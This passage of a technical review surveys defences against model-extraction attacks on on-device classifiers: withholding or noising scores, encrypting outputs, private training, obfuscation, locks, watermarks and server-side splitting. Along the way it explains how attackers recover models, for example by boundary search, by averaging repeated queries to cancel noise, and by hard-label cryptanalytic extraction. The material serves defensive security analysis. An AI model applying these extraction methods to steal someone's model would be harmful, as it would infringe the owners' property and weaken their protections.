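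The attacker loses the information in the scores. A picture of a lorry might score 8 per cent for "car" and almost nothing for "frog", and a surrogate trained on those scores can learn how the model relates the three classes. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a defence for classifiers, cites an experiment in which removing this pattern among the wrong answers eliminated most of the benefit of training on scores.

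Logistic regression, a simple model often used for credit decisions, shows what the loss costs in queries. It calculates a probability $p$ of approval from $d$ measurements:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b.$$

If the model returns $p$ exactly, each query gives the attacker one linear equation, and $d+1$ suitable queries reveal every parameter. With 100 measurements, that takes 101 queries. If the model returns only "approve" or "refuse", the attacker has to search for the boundary between the two answers. They take one approved and one refused applicant, query the point halfway between, and repeat on the half where the answer changes. Twenty steps locate a boundary point to about a millionth of the starting distance, and 100 such points determine the boundary. The attack then takes about 2,000 queries, 20 times as many, which is two seconds on a device that answers each query in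 a millisecond.

Neural networks have no such fixed ratio, because the choice of inputs can matter more than the form of the answer. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attack that copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using 5,000 queries and the classifier's full scores. The copy was 88.8 per cent accurate, compared with 93.9 per cent for the original. Five older attacks with the same number of queries and access to full scores reached only 10.7 to 13.4 per cent, little better than guessing among ten classes. The paper reports that its attack works less well when the classifier returns only its top answer.

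*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) showed in experiments that an attacker can reconstruct a network exactly from its top answers alone, but the attack needed so many queries and so much computation that it suited only networks with few neurons. Other researchers then presented a version whose queries and computation grow only polynomially with the network's size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that this always holds. A neuron that is almost always active can block the attack until the attacker sees it switch off, which becomes exponentially harder to observe in deeper networks. The paper also offers a partial workaround, which recovers the neuron's parameters from later layers. Small, shallow networks, the kind that microcontrollers run, are therefore the most exposed.

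Withholding scores is a weaker defence on a device than at an endpoint. The scores stay in working memory until the program discards them, so an owner who can read that memory or edit the program can recover them. The provider therefore has to hide the last steps of the calculation, for example in a locked chip, but doesn't have to store a query count there.

### Adding noise to the scores

Some applications need scores, so researchers have looked for ways to make them less useful to attackers. A service can round the scores or add random noise to them. *QUEEN* (2024) includes rounding to one decimal place among the defences it compares.

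*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the amount of noise added to a model's scores in proportion to the typical gap between the two highest scores. This makes it possible to predict how much a given amount of noise will reduce the model's usefulness, with average errors of 0.6 to 1.4 per cent across more than 30 combinations of model and data set. The paper also proves a lower limit on how many times an attacker must repeat a query to recover the clean scores.

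Averaging repeated answers reduces noise because independent errors tend to cancel out. If the noise in one answer has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ answers has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Reducing the noise to a tenth therefore takes 100 queries per input. At an endpoint with per-query pricing, this multiplies the attacker's bill by 100. On a device with no working query limit, 5,000 inputs with 100 repetitions each take just over eight minutes at a millisecond per answer.

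The device could calculate the noise from the input and a secret key, so that the same picture always produced the same noisy scores. Attackers can get around this too by sending several slightly altered versions of a picture and averaging the results, a method listed in *QUEEN*.

*ADS-C* replaces random noise with changes to the scores that are meant to harm a copy trained on them. It uses a hidden model as a stand-in for the attacker's surrogate to find the most damaging change, then keeps that change small enough that the top answer stays the same, so honest users lose no accuracy. An attacker can ignore the scores and train on the unaltered top answers, so the method can't protect a model better than returning only the top answer. A device would also need memory for the stand-in model.

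If an attacker uses only the model's top answers, the provider has to make some of them wrong to mislead the attacker. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested a defence that changed each answer with a probability of 10 per cent, on models that classify linked items, such as accounts connected by payments. The paper's attack, designed for top answers and few queries, still outperformed the other attacks tested. The paper concludes that extraction remains hard to prevent even with this defence, which also makes the model less accurate for legitimate users.

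### Encrypting the answer for a server

Huckelberry and colleagues suggest encrypting the model's outputs. Many microcontrollers send their results to a server or another processor, and nobody needs to read them on the way. If the device encrypts each result for that receiver, someone who feeds it 50,000 pictures gets only unreadable messages, which they can't use to train a surrogate. To read the results, they would also have to break into the receiving system. A hosted service can't use this defence because its customers have to read the answers.

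The encryption must also hide patterns in the messages that could reveal the answer. A person detector has only two answers, so if the device encrypts "yes" the same way every time, an attacker can sort the pictures into two groups without the key. Including a new random number in each message prevents this. All messages should also have the same length, and the device should send them on a fixed schedule, because if a camera transmits only when it sees a person, the transmission itself reveals the answer.

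Encryption adds little overhead. If encrypting a 16-byte message takes 5,000 clock cycles (an illustrative figure), a 100 MHz processor needs 0.05 milliseconds, compared with at least 36 milliseconds for an inference in the *Breaking TinyML* tests. The fixed schedule adds more. A camera that detects 20 people a day could report them in 320 bytes, but sending one 16-byte message a second adds up to 1.4 MB a day. Sending one batch of results an hour would let the radio sleep in between, but alerts would arrive later.

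This protection suits a vibration sensor that reports to a factory's maintenance server. It fails when the device acts on the model's output, because an attacker can observe the action. For example, an attacker can hold pictures up to a face-recognition lock and see whether it opens. It also fails for a phone app that has to show its user the result.

An owner may also see the results in the manufacturer's app after the server decrypts them. An attacker can then read the answers in the app, but the server can count them and limit how many it shows, which restores a rate limit even though the model runs on the device. However, the server receives the answers without the inputs, so it can't run a detector such as PRADA. Huckelberry and colleagues proposed encryption as a first line of defence and left testing to later research.

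### Training a model with noise

A defence built into the model during training adds no work for the device. Trieu and colleagues tested whether differentially private training could serve as such a defence. It is normally used to stop people from finding out whether a particular record was in the training data.

In ordinary training, each example suggests a small change to the parameters, called its gradient $g_i$. In private training, the developer shortens every gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds the gradients of a batch together, and adds random noise:

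$$\tilde g=\sum_i g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I).$$

The noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Trieu and colleagues expected a noisier model to have smoother decision boundaries, so that an attacker with a fixed number of queries would produce a copy that performs worse relative to the original.

The researchers trained a small network, LeNet, to detect a fault in a car component from sensor recordings. The model ran on a nearby server, and the attacker controlled a device that could query it and saw only the top answer. The attacker queried the model with 15 or 30 per cent of the 1,320 test recordings and an equal number of synthetic ones made by adding slight random changes, for a total of 396 or 792 queries. The researchers ran the attack with five random seeds at each of 11 noise levels, then compared the accuracy of the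 original model and the attacker's surrogate on the remaining recordings.

The table shows how many percentage points the surrogate was behind the original. The figures for 396 queries are approximate, and the first comes from subtracting the two reported accuracies.

| Noise multiplier | Gap with 396 queries | Gap with 792 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 15 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | about 10 | 5.2 |
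| 2.0 | about 5 | 2.4 |

Trieu and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that noise makes copying harder. They treat a larger accuracy gap between the original model and the attacker's surrogate as a sign of better protection, but the gap shrank as the noise increased. The task had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. In the test with 396 queries, noise reduced the original's accuracy from about 72 to 60 per cent and the surrogate's only from about 57 to 55.

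The study did not test extraction on a model trained without noise, so it can't show whether private training helped. It also measured the surrogate's accuracy but not its fidelity, so the surrogate may have agreed with the original more or less often than the accuracy gap suggests.

The number of queries made a clearer difference. With little noise, doubling the number raised the surrogate's accuracy from about 57 to 62 per cent. An attacker who holds the device can make more than 792 queries. Private training still helps protect the people in the training data. It barely affects response time, but the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the model. AlexNet, a larger network, lost about 35 per cent on the same task as the noise multiplier rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

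### Obfuscation and locks

Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe several obfuscation tools for phone apps. ModelObfuscator renames the parts of a network, hides its parameters and disguises its structure, which makes the app larger but doesn't reduce accuracy. CustomDLCoder turns the model into ordinary program code, so the app contains no separate model file to copy.

These tools make it harder to steal the file or understand the code, but they have no effect on an attacker who sends queries. The DeMistify tests showed that attackers can often run an obfuscated model inside its own app. Hiding the structure may also achieve less on a microcontroller, because the attacker has fewer possible structures to guess from. According to Huckelberry and colleagues, a popular library for these chips supports only 130 operations, compared with over 1,400 in full TensorFlow, and many developers start from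 a few public designs such as MobileNetV1 and SqueezeNet.

A lock makes a stolen model useless outside a particular device or app. One method secretly reorders the numbers that enter a layer. If $W$ is the layer's table of parameters, $x$ its input and $P$ the reordering, the device stores $WP^{\top}$ and calculates

$$(WP^{\top})(Px)=Wx.$$

Anyone who copies the stored table without knowing the secret order $P$ gets meaningless results. TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard use this idea for language models and keep the secret order in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The attack on ArrowCloak showed that such an order can be a weak secret.

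Other locks rely on the app or the input. MMGuard adds an input for the owner's signature, so the model works properly only in the genuine app. EdgePro locks selected neurons with secret values. Another system trains an image model to recognise only pictures in a particular visual style. A small program on the device first applies that style to each picture, which adds work to every query.

Locking a model to a device can stop a competitor from copying one phone's file to a thousand others. But the genuine device unlocks the model for every query, including the attacker's, so the attacker can still train a surrogate on its answers. For AI that runs on customers' equipment, Microsoft (2026) recommends using attestation to check the software before releasing parameters or keys to it. This doesn't stop an attacker who leaves the device unaltered.

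### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden feature that helps an owner prove a model is theirs. A common type is a set of secret inputs to which the model gives unusual answers. Suppose an owner chooses 20 pictures and assigns each a wrong label from a set of ten classes. If an unrelated model has a one-in-ten chance of giving each chosen label, the probability that it matches 16 or more is below one in a trillion. That many matches from a suspect model would be strong evidence of copying.

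Developers usually add a watermark during training, which is too late for the many models already in use. *THEMIS* (2025) presents a tool that adds watermarks to finished on-device models. It makes the model file writable and works out the new parameters from the calculations the model does to produce an answer. The tool succeeded in 327 of 403 real apps (81 per cent), with what the paper calls a reasonable loss of usefulness.

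A watermark adds little or no computation on the device, but it doesn't prevent extraction. It is also better evidence against someone who copied the file than against someone who trained a surrogate. An attacker who queried the model with ordinary photographs probably never sent any of the 20 secret pictures, so the surrogate may not have learned the unusual answers. The owner could attach the mark to more ordinary inputs, but honest users would then get more wrong answers.

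The owner must also find the copy and be able to query it. This is possible if a rival sells the copied model in a product, but not if someone uses it privately to find inputs that fool the original. A thief may also retrain the model to remove the mark, or add a mark of their own. *THEMIS* acknowledges that others could misuse its method for changing finished models.

### Where defence research has gone

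Most researchers who protect on-device models have tried to hide the parameters. The selection table in the 2026 review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues lists 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences, 61 in total. The introduction gives the total as 71, without explaining the difference.

| Main method | Defence papers |
|---|---|
| Splitting the model, usually to keep part of it in a TEE | 15 |
| Access control, including licences and locks | 8 |
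| Obfuscation | 8 |
| Making TEEs more efficient | 6 |
| Extending TEEs, for example to graphics processors | 7 |

The review doesn't describe any of the 44 defences as limiting or monitoring queries. Penetralium, one of the systems that split a model, slightly changes the probabilities it returns, but its purpose is to protect the training data.

The selection doesn't prove that nobody has worked on the problem, because it omits SODA and may have missed other detectors. The search terms for defences included "TEE", "obfuscation" and "differential privacy", but nothing about queries, rate limits or monitoring. Still, if query monitoring were common, searches for the general terms "defense" and "model protection" would probably have turned up some examples.

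None of the 44 papers deals with inputs altered to fool a model, which are the subject of 6 of the 17 attack papers. Hiding the parameters gives little protection against those attacks if the attacker can still query the model freely and train a surrogate.

### Keeping the valuable part off the device

A provider can also decide not to ship the model. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. Its entry on model distribution, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB, warns that putting models on edge devices can give attackers more ways to attack the system, and advises developers to consider serving models from the cloud.

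The entry also suggests calculating a model's features on the server. Features are the numbers a program derives from raw data before the model uses them, such as the strength of different frequencies in a sound recording. If the device calculates them, an attacker can learn exactly what form the model's input takes. Moving the calculation to the server reveals less to the attacker, but the user's raw data has to leave the device.

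The advice concerns access to the model itself. An attacker can still query a hosted model, as Anthropic's account of 16 million exchanges shows. Moving everything to a server also gives up the speed, privacy and low running costs that led the provider to run the model on the device.

A provider can keep some of the protection of rate limits and query monitoring by putting only the less valuable abilities on the device. For example, a plant identification app might use an on-device model for 200 common species and a server model for 10,000. If 95 per cent of photographs show common species, only 5 per cent have to go to the server. Someone who copies the on-device model can identify only those 200 species, and still has to get past the server's rate limit and query monitoring to copy the ability to identify the rest.

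The division works only if the small model can flag plants it can't identify, and if the common cases are worth less to a rival than the rare ones. A pedestrian detector in a car meets neither condition well, because it has to work without a connection and the ability worth copying is the one the car needs at every moment. With SLIP and other designs that split a single model between device and server, developers don't have to choose which abilities to protect, but every query needs the server.
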